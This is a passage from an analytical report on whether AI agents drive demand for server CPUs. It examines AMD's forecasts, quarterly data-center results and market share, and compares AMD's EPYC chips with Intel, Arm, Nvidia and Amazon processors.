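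AMD's 1:1 ratio would displace far fewer GPUs than Arm's forecast would. Suppose a site uses chips like Kestrel's, at 360 watts per CPU and 700 per GPU, and all its power goes to these chips. With 790 kilowatts it can run 1,000 GPUs and 250 CPUs, a ratio of one CPU to four GPUs. At 1:1, the same power runs 745 of each, which is 495 more CPUs and 255 fewer GPUs, a loss of about a quarter of the GPUs. Newer GPUs draw more power than an H100, so the loss would be smaller if the CPUs stayed the same, but larger CPUs would increase it.

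A data center with fewer GPUs does not necessarily complete less work. If its GPUs wait for a third of the day because it has too few CPU cores, trading a quarter of the GPUs for enough cores to remove the wait could keep output about the same. An operator whose GPUs seldom wait would lose capacity by making that trade.

CPU demand can still be additive industry-wide if the total power supply grows. Su said on the call that much more data-center power would become available in 2027. Operators can also put the CPU racks away from the GPUs. *Beyond Energy* ran its agents' containers on separate cloud machines that reached the model over a network. A few hundredths of a second of network delay hardly matters for a tool call that lasts several seconds. Sandboxes could therefore run in older data centers that have spare power but can't support dense GPU racks.

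Some power is also available inside GPU data centers. Vercellino and colleagues cite earlier research by Patel and colleagues, which found that clusters running language models for users consumed about 21% less power than their maximum rating. The KAIROS system reduces consumption further by slowing the GPU's clock when memory is plentiful and agents are making good progress. In one test, it cut average GPU power from 368 to 241 watts while keeping nearly all agents above a target speed. At Arm's 4.4 watts per core, the 127 watts saved per GPU would power about 29 CPU cores. An operator couldn't safely count on all of that power, because the system returns the GPU to full speed whenever agents fall behind.

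KAIROS, by Yuan and colleagues, states that serving the model on GPUs remains the dominant use of power in agentic work. If so, CPUs are still far from using half of a gigawatt. But the paper assumes that GPUs dominate and does not test it. It reports savings in GPU power only and gives no comparable figures for the CPUs that ran the tools. Its results can show how much power a GPU needs when serving agents, but not how power is divided between GPUs and CPUs.

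### Two large clusters

Dividing a production cluster's CPU cores by its GPUs might seem to offer a more direct check. *SwarmX* describes a deployment with 880 GPUs and more than a million CPU cores, or over 1,100 cores per GPU, which would far exceed even Arm's forecast.

Most of those cores have nothing to do with agents, however. The service that runs on more than a million cores converts videos from one format to another. It uses only CPUs, and the researchers describe it as "not AI-native". The scheduler's 44% to 52% reduction in the slowest response times also came from this service. Another service, which reads text in videos, uses tens of thousands of CPU cores, and a third, which analyzes people and objects, uses the 880 GPUs. The researchers also tested the scheduler on agents' tool calls but left out the results for lack of space.

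The deployment therefore provides no CPU-to-GPU ratio for agents, but it offers some support for Papermaster's account of bottlenecks. Application teams valued the scheduler partly because it stopped them from adding GPU capacity when CPU work was causing a delay.

A Harvard study comes closer to real use of agents. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26 days of activity in July and August 2026 on a university research cluster with 122,000 CPU cores and 2,000 GPUs, or 61 cores per GPU. The researchers identified users of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex from the programs running on the login machines.

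| | Share belonging to users of agents |
|---|---|
| Users | 19.5% |
| Submitted jobs | 55.8% |
| CPU core-hours | 29.1% |
| GPU-hours | 42.7% |

People with agents used much more than their proportional share of both CPU and GPU time, but the excess was larger for GPUs. These shares work out to about 45% fewer core-hours per GPU-hour for people with agents than for everyone else. If agents mainly created CPU work, we would expect their ratio to be higher.

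The Harvard figures leave out the GPUs that generate the agents' text, because the models behind these agents mostly run in the data centers of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures count only the jobs that agents and their users submitted, many of which involve training or running other models. In Papermaster's terms, these jobs are tool work, which he describes as running on CPUs. The study shows that tool work can need many GPUs, and that research users of agents do not fit his description.

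The comparison cannot show that agents caused the difference because, as the Harvard researchers note, users with and without agents are different populations. Machine-learning researchers probably took up coding agents earlier than most other scientists, and they needed GPUs anyway. The shares also cover everything these people ran, including jobs they might have submitted by hand. A university cluster also differs from a commercial service, where thousands of customers' agents compile programs and run tests.

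The cluster also had spare capacity. All users consumed a total of 35.7 million CPU-hours and 724,120 GPU-hours. If every core and GPU was available throughout the 26 days, that was about 47% of the CPU capacity and 58% of the GPU capacity. Even though agents submitted more than half of the jobs, a larger share of the cores than of the GPUs was free.

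## AMD's server sales and market forecast

Papermaster concludes that demand for CPUs will benefit AMD, which had already forecast that demand in dollars. In November 2025, AMD told investment analysts it expected a server CPU market of roughly $60 billion, growing 18% a year. In May 2026, alongside its first-quarter results, it raised the forecast to more than $120 billion by 2030, growing more than 35% a year, according to Ehsan's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says CPUs Will Match GPUs 1-to-1*.

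### A forecast that doubled in six months

Ehsan gives no year for the $60 billion, but it must also be a figure for 2030. Working back through five years of growth gives nearly the same market in 2025 for both forecasts:

| Forecast | Market in 2030 | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Implied market in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $60 billion | 18% | 2.3 times | $26 billion |
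| May 2026 | $120 billion | 35% | 4.5 times | $27 billion |

If the market had already been worth $60 billion in 2025, growth of 18% a year would have taken it to $137 billion by 2030, and the May forecast would have been a cut.

AMD therefore kept its estimate of the current market and changed only its growth forecast. At 35% a year, sales would reach about $36 billion in 2026, $49 billion in 2027 and $66 billion in 2028. More than half of the total increase comes in the last two years of the forecast, so results from 2026 can't confirm much of it.

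The forecast is in dollars, which makes it hard to translate into computing capacity. Server CPU shipments are growing by about 20% a year. At that pace, revenue growth of 35% a year would require revenue per chip to rise 12.5% a year, or about 80% by 2030. Chips with more cores cost more, so they could provide much of that increase. Higher prices for the same chips would also help AMD reach $120 billion, but they wouldn't add cores for agents to use.

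Su cited customers' long-term plans and AMD's analysis of workloads as the basis for the forecast. To reproduce it, an outsider would also need to know how many agents AMD expects, how many cores each one occupies and what a core will cost. In the footnotes to *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026), AMD uses the number of threads a CPU can run as a stand-in for the number of agents when it compares chips, but warns that actual capacity depends on the workload, model, memory and software.

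The number of agents a CPU can serve depends heavily on what they are doing. AMD's largest new CPU has 256 cores and runs 512 threads. The Claude Haiku agents that Zheng and colleagues measured used 13% of a core on average, so the chip could serve about 1,900 of them if it had enough memory and their bursts of work never coincided. If every agent were running tests on eight cores, it could serve only 32. A thread count alone therefore can't support a market forecast, though AMD may have used a better method for its own.

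At the Advancing AI event in July, Su based the case for growth on overall AI use. *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps* (Morgan, 2026) describes her chart of worldwide token consumption, which the research firm Exponential View put at 35 quadrillion tokens a month in February. She also expected inference (running trained models) to make up 60% of the accelerator market in 2026, up from about half in 2025. Both trends are good for AMD, but GPUs process most of those tokens, and neither trend shows how much CPU work accompanies each token.

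In November, AMD forecast that its own server revenue would double in 2027, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*. If AMD has about a third of the market's revenue, doubling its sales would expand the market by about a third even if no other company sold more CPUs. The market forecast from May therefore looks low for 2027, unless AMD expects to take sales from its rivals. It could still be right for 2030 if growth slows later.

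### CPU and GPU sales in 2026

AMD's releases combine EPYC CPUs, Instinct GPUs and other products in a single Data Center segment. AMD reported segment revenue of $5.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 (AMD, 2026) and $6.7 billion for the second (AMD, 2026). Su put third-quarter segment revenue at $8.5 billion on the earnings call, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). On its calls, AMD gives growth rates for server CPUs but not their revenue in dollars.

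| Quarter of 2026 | Data Center revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Growth in server CPU revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.8 billion | 57% | More than 50% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | 107% | More than 70% (AMD's forecast in May) |
| Third | $8.5 billion | 97% | More than 100% |

The 107% growth in the second quarter overstates the acceleration because it is measured against a weak quarter. A year earlier, US export controls had disrupted sales of AMD's MI308 GPU, and the company took $800 million in inventory and related charges. Segment revenue in that quarter was about $3.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion the quarter before and $4.3 billion the quarter after. In 2026, revenue grew 16% from the previous quarter in the second quarter and 27% in the third.

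AMD's third-quarter results best support Papermaster's account. Su said that server CPU sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled, whereas AMD had forecast growth of just over 80%. The data-center segment as a whole grew 97%, so GPUs and the other products together must have grown by less than 97%. CPUs therefore made up a larger share of AMD's data-center revenue than a year earlier, as we would expect if agents were shifting spending toward CPUs.

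That lead may not last, because AMD was between GPU generations. It began shipping its new MI455X in volume during the third quarter, and Su expected Helios deployments to rise substantially in the fourth. AMD forecasts total revenue of $17 billion for the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026). Much of that increase will probably come from Helios racks, whose GPUs cost far more than their CPUs.

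### The sixth-generation EPYC line

AMD launched its sixth generation of server CPUs, the EPYC 9006 series, at Advancing AI. The series has four families of chips, which AMD assigns to running agents and their sandboxes, hosting GPUs, and running the databases and business software that agents use:

| Family | Main features | Work for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 9006 SP7 | Up to 256 cores; faster versions run at up to 5 gigahertz | Large numbers of sandboxes; the faster versions host GPUs |
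| 9006 SP8 | 8 to 128 cores, with low-power models | Business software, and sandboxes where power is limited |
| 9006X SP7 | Three times the cache per core of the standard SP7 | Searching and analyzing large amounts of data, and simulation |
| 9006 LP, formerly Verano | Up to 5 gigahertz, with low-power memory | Hosting GPUs in the next generation of AI racks |

Cache is fast memory on the chip itself, which helps programs that use the same data repeatedly.

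This division fits the measurements of host CPUs and tools better than Papermaster's single ratio. But these are also ordinary server CPUs. If a company buys an SP8 chip only to run its payroll system, AMD still counts the sale as part of its "portfolio for agentic AI".

AMD claims that the line runs the most agents per watt, per dollar and per rack. It bases all three claims on thread counts or estimated performance instead of measurements of working agents. The per-watt comparison uses a 256-core chip at 400 watts, while AMD's estimate of general computing speed uses the 256-core EPYC 9996 at 600 watts. A buyer therefore can't assume that one chip delivers both the best efficiency and the highest speed.

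A larger chip can bring in more revenue without costing more per core. The EPYC 9996 has a list price of $14,904, compared with $11,988 for the previous generation's 192-core EPYC 9965. That is 24% more per chip but 7% less per core, at about $58 instead of $62. AMD estimates that a server with two of the new chips does 77% more work on a standard test than one with two of the old. Customers who need a fixed amount of computing could buy fewer chips, so higher demand for computing doesn't guarantee higher chip shipments.

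The new line, code-named Venice, explains very little of AMD's growth so far. The fifth generation, Turin, produced most of the sales in 2026. AMD began shipping Venice for revenue only in the third quarter and expected the first systems from server manufacturers in the fourth. Cloud providers plan to start renting it out in early 2027. Su called early demand the strongest for any EPYC generation and said manufacturers had committed to more than 240 designs, 20% more than for Turin. Those commitments give some indication of sales in 2027.

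### Cloud customers

Agents often run on rented machines, so AMD's sales to cloud providers are especially relevant. At Advancing AI, Microsoft announced two new series of Azure virtual machines with EPYC CPUs. Earlier in the year, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Azure and China's Tencent had introduced or expanded services based on Turin. By November, the largest providers offered more than 540 Turin instance types, according to Su.

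An instance type is a configuration that customers can rent, such as eight virtual cores with 32 gigabytes of memory. The number of types indicates how widely providers have adopted AMD's chips, but not how many chips they bought or what customers run on them. A provider might install a hundred thousand CPUs for one type and a few hundred for another. AMD's examples from the first quarter include Google's H4D machines for scientific computing and Azure machines for general use. AMD presented neither as a product for agents.

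Steve Berg, who runs AMD's cloud business for server CPUs, gave two explanations for its gains in an interview at the event. SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI compute fuels AMD cloud infrastructure gains* (2026) quotes him on the "explosion" of agents over less than 18 months. But when asked how AMD had won cloud customers, he cited total cost of ownership (TCO), which includes power and operation as well as the purchase price: "It's always a TCO play when it comes to cloud." By that account, AMD won customers by offering more performance per dollar, an advantage it would also have had with older kinds of software.

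The article also reports that AMD aims for nearly 50% of the cloud "GPU" market by revenue by the end of 2026. "GPU" must be a mistake for "CPU", because Berg runs a CPU business and Nvidia dominates the GPU market.

Su was more direct about agents in November. She said cloud providers had added "significant EPYC capacity" for personal and enterprise agents during the third quarter, and called agents the next "killer app" for CPUs in the cloud. She also said several large AI developers had chosen EPYC for host CPUs, including OpenAI for its first custom accelerators. AMD should know what its largest customers plan to do with their orders, so her statements are better evidence than the count of instance types. But Su didn't say what share of the new capacity was for agents.

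### Whether AMD will lead the server market

Papermaster told Jalbout in July that AMD would probably have the largest share of the server market within a few months. Mercury Research, which tracks shipments of x86 processors, put AMD at 34.5% of server CPUs and Intel at 65.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*). By the third quarter AMD had reached the 35.5% that Lilly reported.

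By this measure, AMD was still far behind Intel. It had gained 7.3 percentage points in the year to the second quarter, and at that pace it would need about two more years to pass Intel. At the third quarter's pace of one point per quarter, it would need more than three years.

However, Intel includes embedded processors for networking and storage equipment in its data-center total, while AMD excludes its own. Dean McCarron, Mercury's president, told Martin that without this difference AMD would have had a 46.4% share in the second quarter, up 2.9 points from the first. Two more quarters of such gains would bring it to about 52% by the end of the year. Papermaster's prediction is plausible on that basis, though AMD's share by the standard count rose slightly less in the third quarter than in the second.

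He may also have meant revenue, which gives large, expensive chips more weight than small ones. Berg's target was measured in revenue and covered only the cloud. AMD's first-quarter Data Center revenue of $5.8 billion was already higher than the $5.05 billion of Intel's Data Center and AI segment, but AMD's figure includes billions of dollars' worth of GPUs, so it doesn't show that AMD is the larger seller of server CPUs.

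Mercury's shares also exclude Arm processors. If Arm chips made up a quarter of all server CPUs, AMD's 35.5% of the x86 market would be about 27% of the total. Shilov (2026), in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, reports figures from the research firm IDC that suggest an even larger role for Arm. But IDC counts the full price of each server, and most of the price of a machine with an Arm CPU and several Nvidia GPUs is for the GPUs, so Arm's share of CPU sales must be much lower than 45%.

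### How much of the growth comes from agents

AMD's growth in server CPUs has three parts: the industry ships more chips, AMD supplies a larger share of them, and AMD earns more for each one. Shipments of x86 server CPUs rose nearly 20% in the second quarter, by Martin's account, and 20% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. Combining these figures with Mercury's shares gives a rough breakdown:

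| Source of growth from a year earlier | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More x86 server CPUs sold by AMD and Intel together | 20% | 20% |
| Larger AMD share | 27% | 31% |
| More revenue per AMD chip | 12% | 28% |
| Combined growth in AMD's server CPU revenue | 70% | 100% |

Multiplying the three sources of growth (1.20 × 1.31 × 1.28) gives roughly 2, or growth of 100%. The second-quarter column uses AMD's minimum revenue forecast. The third-quarter column uses the minimum that "more than doubled" allows, and assumes that AMD's share in the third quarter of 2025 was the same as in the second, 27.2%. Any revenue growth above these minimums belongs in the row for revenue per chip.

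AMD's larger market share contributed the most to its server CPU revenue growth in both quarters. Agents don't obviously explain the gain in share, because an agent that needs more CPU cores can also use Intel's. Papermaster himself traced AMD's gains back to 2017, and Berg credited performance per dollar. If AMD had kept the share it had a year earlier, its server CPU revenue would have grown by about 34% in the second quarter and 53% in the third.

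Intel's supply problems may explain part of the shift toward AMD. Intel's investors worried in October about its ability to meet demand, as Wheatley reports, while Su said AMD had secured the wafers, memory and other components it needed. Customers who prefer Intel but can't get enough of its CPUs may buy AMD's, and could switch back when Intel's supply improves. Intel has also signed ten long-term agreements to supply CPUs, including one with Google, according to Martin, which will make it harder for AMD to keep gaining at the same pace.

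#### Prices and larger chips

The rise in revenue per chip could come from higher prices or from customers choosing larger models. Morgan reports that prices of CPUs, GPUs, memory and other components are rising because demand for AI computing exceeds supply. Intel's results suggest that the combined effect of higher prices and larger models can be large. Its data-center revenue grew 59% in the second quarter, but Mercury's figures imply that it shipped only about 8% more server CPUs than a year earlier. The comparison is rough because Intel's data-center group also sells other products, but the growth in shipments is too small to explain the growth in revenue.

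AMD's profit margins suggest that it did more than raise prices on the same chips. Its adjusted gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 56% in the second quarter, up from about 54% a year earlier excluding charges for export controls. A large price increase on unchanged chips should have raised the margin more than that. Costlier components and chips with more cores would raise revenue and costs together. But the margin covers the whole company, so growing sales of less profitable products could have hidden the effect of higher CPU prices.

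The average AMD server chip also sells for far less than the models AMD features in its presentations about agents. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) puts server CPU shipments at 8.13 million in the third quarter. AMD's 35.5% share would be about 2.9 million chips. Even if CPUs had brought in all of the segment's $8.5 billion, AMD would have received less than $3,000 per chip, a fifth of the EPYC 9996's list price. Large customers get discounts, but many of these chips must also have far fewer than 256 cores. Revenue per chip could rise a lot if agents do lead customers to buy larger models.

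#### Ordinary growth and replacement

Some of the remaining growth would have happened without agents. Companies regularly replace old servers, and cloud providers add machines for websites, databases and video. Su said AMD had won dozens of first-time customers among banks, retailers, hospitals and communications companies in the third quarter. These companies may be preparing for agents or replacing aging Intel servers. AMD hasn't published sales figures that separate the two.

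AMD's November 2025 forecast of 18% market growth is a rough baseline, because the company made it before raising its expectations for agents. If 18% is the market's ordinary growth, and AMD's server CPU revenue would have grown 53% in the third quarter had its market share not changed, then agents, higher prices and other factors AMD had not expected account for about 35 percentage points, or roughly a third of the growth it reported.

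The true figure could be higher, because the 18% probably already included some demand from agents, and some customers may have switched to AMD because its chips have many cores for sandboxes. It could also be much lower, because the 35 points include price increases caused by shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity. These causes overlap, since when manufacturers can't produce more chips, new demand from agents raises prices for every buyer, including those who run no agents.

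Limited supply also means that AMD's sales don't measure demand directly. In May, Su expected server growth to accelerate "as we scale supply to meet demand", which implies that AMD could already have sold more than it made. After meeting AMD's main manufacturer, TSMC, in Taiwan in October, she said supply would increase substantially in the coming year. As supply catches up, shipments should grow well above 20% a year if agents need many more CPUs, and growth in revenue per chip should slow if shortages account for most of its recent rise.

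## Competitors for the new CPU demand

Papermaster expects AMD to benefit because, he says, agents' tools run on x86. Even if they do, Intel could benefit too, since it also sells x86 chips. In 2026, Arm and Nvidia began selling new Arm-based CPUs marketed for agents, and Amazon promoted its own for the same purpose.

### Moving a tool from x86 to Arm

A company moving a database from x86 to Arm has to rebuild it or run it more slowly through a translator. Programs in Python or JavaScript are easier to move because an interpreter runs them, and both kinds of CPU have interpreters. Any trouble usually comes from libraries with compiled parts. Most popular libraries have Arm versions, but an old one that a company wrote for itself may not.

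In the invoice example, the operator would rebuild the sandbox's container image for Arm, and the agent would run the same commands. The results could still differ, because compilers for Arm often merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once, while a standard x86 build rounds twice. If the invoice program is written in C and uses floating-point numbers, a total on the border between $107.49 and $107.50 could come out differently on the two machines. Every test could then pass on Arm while the error remains on the company's x86 servers.

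A short script that the model has just written has no such history and can run on either kind of CPU. Commercial software without an Arm version can't move to Arm, but the agent's sandbox doesn't have to run on the same kind of CPU as the software it uses. An agent on an Arm server can query a database on an x86 server over the network, regardless of their different instruction sets. Papermaster's premise is therefore a much stronger reason to expect x86 CPUs to keep running existing business software than to expect them to win the new demand for sandboxes and orchestration.

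Existing software may also need more CPUs. TechSpot argues that nobody will rewrite email servers, databases and accounting systems for GPUs, and that agents will send them millions of transactions where a person would generate dozens. This is close to Papermaster's reasoning about tools, but it comes from an article about Arm's new chip. It supports a forecast of higher demand for CPUs in general.

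Ordinary companies tend to stay with x86 out of habit. *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026) reports that C.R. Howdyshell, who runs Advizex, called Nvidia's Arm CPUs "a heavier lift initially" because companies set standards and keep to them until something else has proved itself. Advizex installs Nvidia systems, so he has a reason to play down such obstacles. Intel argues on its community site that companies stayed with x86 because of their software, even though PowerPC, Alpha and MIPS chips performed impressively. Arm has an advantage that those designs lacked, because the largest cloud companies now make their own Arm servers and have already moved many programs to them.

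### The cloud companies' own chips

Amazon's Graviton is the best-known CPU that a cloud company designed for its own data centers. The latest Graviton has 192 cores, which Arm designed and licensed to Amazon. Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt are also Arm-based.

Meta's order is the most relevant to Papermaster's argument. Peddie reports in *If you want to do AI, you need an NPU, right?* that Meta signed a multibillion-dollar deal for Graviton CPUs to run AI agents. Meta writes much of its own software and can recompile it, so the deal is weak evidence of what a bank or a hospital would do. But it shows that a very large buyer doesn't consider x86 necessary for agents.

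Cloud providers' own chips affect AMD's sales differently than Intel's do. When Amazon uses its Graviton chips in its own servers, it pays for design and manufacturing but not a CPU vendor's profit margin. AMD's cloud chief had credited AMD's gains with cloud providers to total cost of ownership, and the providers' own chips compete on the same measure. The providers still need x86 machines to rent to customers whose programs require them, but AMD's largest customers are also its competitors for the rest of the work.

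### Arm's AGI CPU

Arm, which had previously only licensed designs to other companies, introduced its first finished processor, the AGI CPU, in March 2026. The largest version has 136 cores and is rated at 300 watts. According to Arm's product brief, a 128-core version is designed for low total cost, and a 64-core version gives each core about twice the memory bandwidth, the amount of data the core can exchange with memory per second.

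Meta is the lead customer for Arm's AGI CPU. SiliconANGLE's *Arm launches 136-core AGI CPU for data centers* (2026) also lists OpenAI, Cloudflare, Cerebras and SAP as customers, and says Lenovo and other manufacturers were already shipping servers. Arm gave no order sizes with the list. OpenAI also chose AMD's EPYC as host CPU for its first custom accelerators, so a customer of one CPU supplier may also buy from its competitors.

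Arm claims more than twice the performance per rack of comparable x86 systems, though this is "based on estimates", according to a footnote in the brief. In its launch statement, Arm attributed the advantage to higher memory bandwidth, more work per thread, and x86 cores that slow one another down under sustained load.

The claim is from March, and Intel showed a much denser rack in June. Intel's rack has 36,864 cores at about 100 kilowatts, or 369 cores per kilowatt, compared with 227 in Arm's air-cooled rack. For Arm to do twice as much work with the same power, each of its cores would have to do more than three times the work of an Intel core. Intel's small cores are slower, but probably not by that much.

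Arm also has a commercial reason to compare its product with x86 CPUs. The Next Platform points out that Arm can hardly compare it with the Arm CPUs that cloud companies designed, because Arm earns money from those too. But one of them, Amazon's Graviton, is an obvious alternative for a buyer already willing to leave x86.

### Nvidia's Vera

*NVIDIA Vera CPU Is Architected For The Agentic AI Era* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Nvidia's CPU has only 88 cores, which Nvidia designed itself for high single-core speed. Each core runs two threads. The chip's memory bandwidth is 1.2 terabytes per second, or nearly 14 gigabytes per second per core, more than twice the per-core bandwidth of Arm's 136-core chip.

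One way Vera reaches customers is as the default CPU in every Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia's main system for large AI models, as Techzine notes. A customer who buys that rack has already bought its host CPUs, so AMD can't win the sale with a better EPYC. AMD's Helios rack likewise comes with AMD's own CPUs, but Nvidia sells far more GPUs than AMD.

Nvidia also sells racks with no GPUs. In November 2026, it announced one for scientific computing with 192 Vera CPUs, or 16,896 cores. The rack uses the same chassis, power supply and cooling as Nvidia's GPU racks, which should make it easier for existing customers to install. The German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ) selected Vera for its next supercomputer. Based on its own tests, Nvidia claims twice the energy efficiency of x86 CPUs.

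Climate simulation isn't agent work, and many of the servers Nvidia sold earlier weren't used for agents either. Nvidia says it has shipped hundreds of thousands of standalone servers with Grace, Vera's predecessor. *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'* (Roach, 2026) says these deployments included non-agentic work. The shipments are good evidence that customers will run ordinary programs on Nvidia's Arm CPUs, but weak evidence of demand from agents.

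Nvidia's next step is to put Vera in ordinary company servers. Vera had been available only in full racks, but in December Nvidia announced Vera RTX Pro servers in standard sizes with two or eight GPUs. Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others are to sell them from the first half of 2027. Until now, these servers used Intel and AMD CPUs. Nvidia advertises up to 200 times the performance of x86 servers for certain applications, but it is comparing a server with GPUs to servers without them. Martin notes that Nvidia's public materials don't compare the new servers with the same GPU servers running Intel or AMD CPUs, which is the comparison a buyer would need.

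In *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test*, Liang (2026) considers it necessary for cloud providers to adopt Nvidia's Vera CPU if it is to seriously challenge Intel and AMD. Providers that design their own CPUs may be hard to persuade. Liang (2026) suggests in *Nvidia's Vera CPU targets go beyond Intel and AMD* that Vera also targets Amazon's and Google's CPUs.

### Intel's Xeons

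Intel has the same x86 advantage as AMD, so Papermaster's premise gives customers no reason to prefer either company. Kevork Kechichian, who leads Intel's data-center group, used almost the same words as Papermaster when Intel announced a joint system with the AI chip company SambaNova: "The data center software ecosystem is built on x86, and it runs on Xeon." The system pairs Xeon CPUs with other processors that run the model, and Intel expected to offer it in the second half of 2026.

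Intel's main product for the demand for many cores is Xeon 6+, code-named Clearwater Forest. It has up to 288 small "efficiency" cores and 576 megabytes of shared cache, according to MySmartPrice's *Where AI Goes to Work, It Keeps Running Into Intel*. Intel claims that each core does 17% more work per clock cycle than before. CIO and Leader reports that Intel also claims the highest "agent density" available at about 100 kilowatts per rack, though how many agents a rack can run depends on how much work each one does. Like AMD, Intel also offers chips with fewer, faster cores.

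The largest versions of the rival chips differ a good deal:

| CPU | Cores | Threads | Instruction set | Named customer or partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Venice | 256 | 512 | x86 | Microsoft Azure |
| Intel Xeon 6+ | 288 | 288 | x86 | Google (long-term agreement for Intel CPUs) |
| Amazon Graviton5 | 192 | 192 | Arm | Meta (deal for Graviton CPUs) |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 136 | Arm | Meta, OpenAI, Cloudflare, Cerebras, SAP |
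| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 176 | Arm | DKRZ |

### The dispute over a special CPU for agents

Arm writes that it designed its processor around what agents require, including many simultaneous tasks, steady speed on every core and plenty of memory, rather than adapting a conventional server processor. Briefly's *Arm says AI agents need a new CPU. Intel doesn't buy it* paraphrases Mohamed Awad, who runs Arm's cloud AI business, as saying that existing x86 processors "weren't designed to run agents" and that their older features waste chip area and power. He was blunter to All About Circuits, saying "We don't support Lotus Notes," a decades-old email and collaboration program.

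Analyst Ben Bajarin (2026), in *Secret Agent CPU*, expects a new "agentic native" class of CPU to join today's data-center CPUs, which he calls "cloud native". He estimates from a model that GPUs sit idle for about 12% to 22% of inference time while an agent calls tools, queries databases, coordinates sub-agents or waits for a person's approval, a delay that no CPU can shorten.

Mike Clark, the chief architect of AMD's Zen cores, and Madhu Rangarajan, a corporate vice president, reject the label. They said in separate talks that AMD did not foresee the wave of agents when it began developing the cores in Venice. Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP and chief Zen architect rebuke claims* quotes a remark in its headline that nobody there "magically" knew four years ago that agents would matter. Their point is that a new core takes years to design, so a chip on sale in 2026 has cores that engineers planned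 before agents were common.

That is convincing for the AGI CPU's cores, which are Arm's Neoverse V3, also used in Amazon's Graviton5. But a company that starts with a finished core can decide much later how many to put on a chip, how much memory to connect and which extras to leave out, so Arm could have made those choices with agents in mind. Even a chip that wasn't designed for agents may suit them, as AMD claims Venice does.

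Kechichian, a former Arm vice president, doubts that there is market demand for specialized agent CPUs, according to the technology site Noqta. He and Awad also disagreed in The Register about multithreading, which lets one core run two threads. Awad argued that putting two jobs on a core doesn't double its bandwidth and only moves the bottleneck. According to Zuhair's *Intel Isn't Impressed By ARM's AGI CPU*, Kechichian replied that Arm was presenting its cores' lack of multithreading as a virtue, and pointed out that Nvidia's Vera has the feature. Yet Clearwater Forest, the Intel chip he named as closest to Arm's, has no multithreading either. DeepSeek had trouble with game-playing agents that shared a core with other work, which gives Awad's argument some support, at least for tasks with strict time limits.

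Mann (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as an agentic CPU* that an agent is only a bridge between a model and the applications that companies have run for decades, and that no single chip suits all of those applications because their needs differ. Measurements of tools in this field support Mann, since a web research agent, a document search and a software build affect a CPU very differently. Peddie takes a middle position in *Agentic AI recasts host CPUs*, calling the phrase "agentic CPU" partly marketing gloss but the change in system design real.

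AMD's marketing is less strict than its engineers. The company sells Venice as part of a "portfolio for agentic AI". *AMD splits Zen 7 into three EPYC families for 2028* (James, 2026) reports that it has also started selling server CPUs "by the agent". AMD's plan for three EPYC families in 2028 fits Mann's view that different work needs different chips.

### Many cores, fast cores or memory bandwidth

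Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for fast CPU cores. In a keynote that Mann quotes, he said agents will use CPUs "with very little patience" because the GPUs beside them cost so much. He is right if a GPU has nothing to do until a tool finishes. But a busy GPU can usually work for other agents in the meantime, so a slow tool delays the agent that called it but wastes little GPU time. Even then, the waiting agent's saved computations may take up several gigabytes of GPU memory. Cutting a tool call from ten seconds to eight frees that memory sooner, which helps when the GPU's memory is full.

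Bajarin's estimate that GPUs sit idle 12% to 22% of the time puts a rough limit on what removing that idle time is worth. At the cloud prices in Chung and colleagues' study, $6.88 an hour for an H100 and five cents for a virtual CPU core, the idle time wastes $0.83 to $1.51 per GPU-hour. That would rent about 16 to 30 virtual cores, or 8 to 15 physical ones. An operator who added more cores than that per GPU only to keep it busy would lose money, even if the new cores removed all the waiting. Newer GPUs cost more, which raises the limit.

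AMD argues that the number of agents running at once matters more than the speed of each. It projects that a 100-kilowatt rack of 256-core Venice chips will deliver 3.3 times the throughput of a Vera rack. It also claims 20% more performance per core than Vera, 2.2 times the throughput per chip and up to 2.8 times as many agents per watt.

These claims can't all be true of one chip under full load. The 256-core Venice has 2.9 times as many cores as Vera, so if it does 2.2 times the work, each of its cores does about a quarter less than one of Vera's. The 20% advantage must come from a different test or from a faster version with fewer cores. AMD's agent comparisons rely on thread counts or estimated performance. Venice also has 2.9 times as many threads, which alone would account for the whole advantage in agents per watt if the two chips draw similar power. Techzine considers the measure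 useful but expects vendors to interpret it in their own favor.

Independent tests are scarce. The hardware site Phoronix ran some of its benchmarks on Vera in May, and Mann reports that Nvidia apparently considered the selection representative of its market. Vera's average score was 10% higher than that of AMD's EPYC 9575F and 55% higher than that of Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P. The 9575F has 64 cores, not the 128 that Mann reports, so Vera has 38% more cores than the AMD chip and 31% fewer than the Intel chip. The AMD chip also belongs to the generation before Venice. Vera did much better in some programs than in others, as one would expect from Mann's argument.

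Memory bandwidth matters most for tools that read large amounts of data. An exact search that has to read a 115-gigabyte collection takes at least 0.1 seconds per pass on Vera and at least 0.14 seconds on Arm's 136-core chip. Bandwidth seems to matter far less for ordinary coding commands. In the Brown University tests, doubling the memory speed changed the median task by about 1%.

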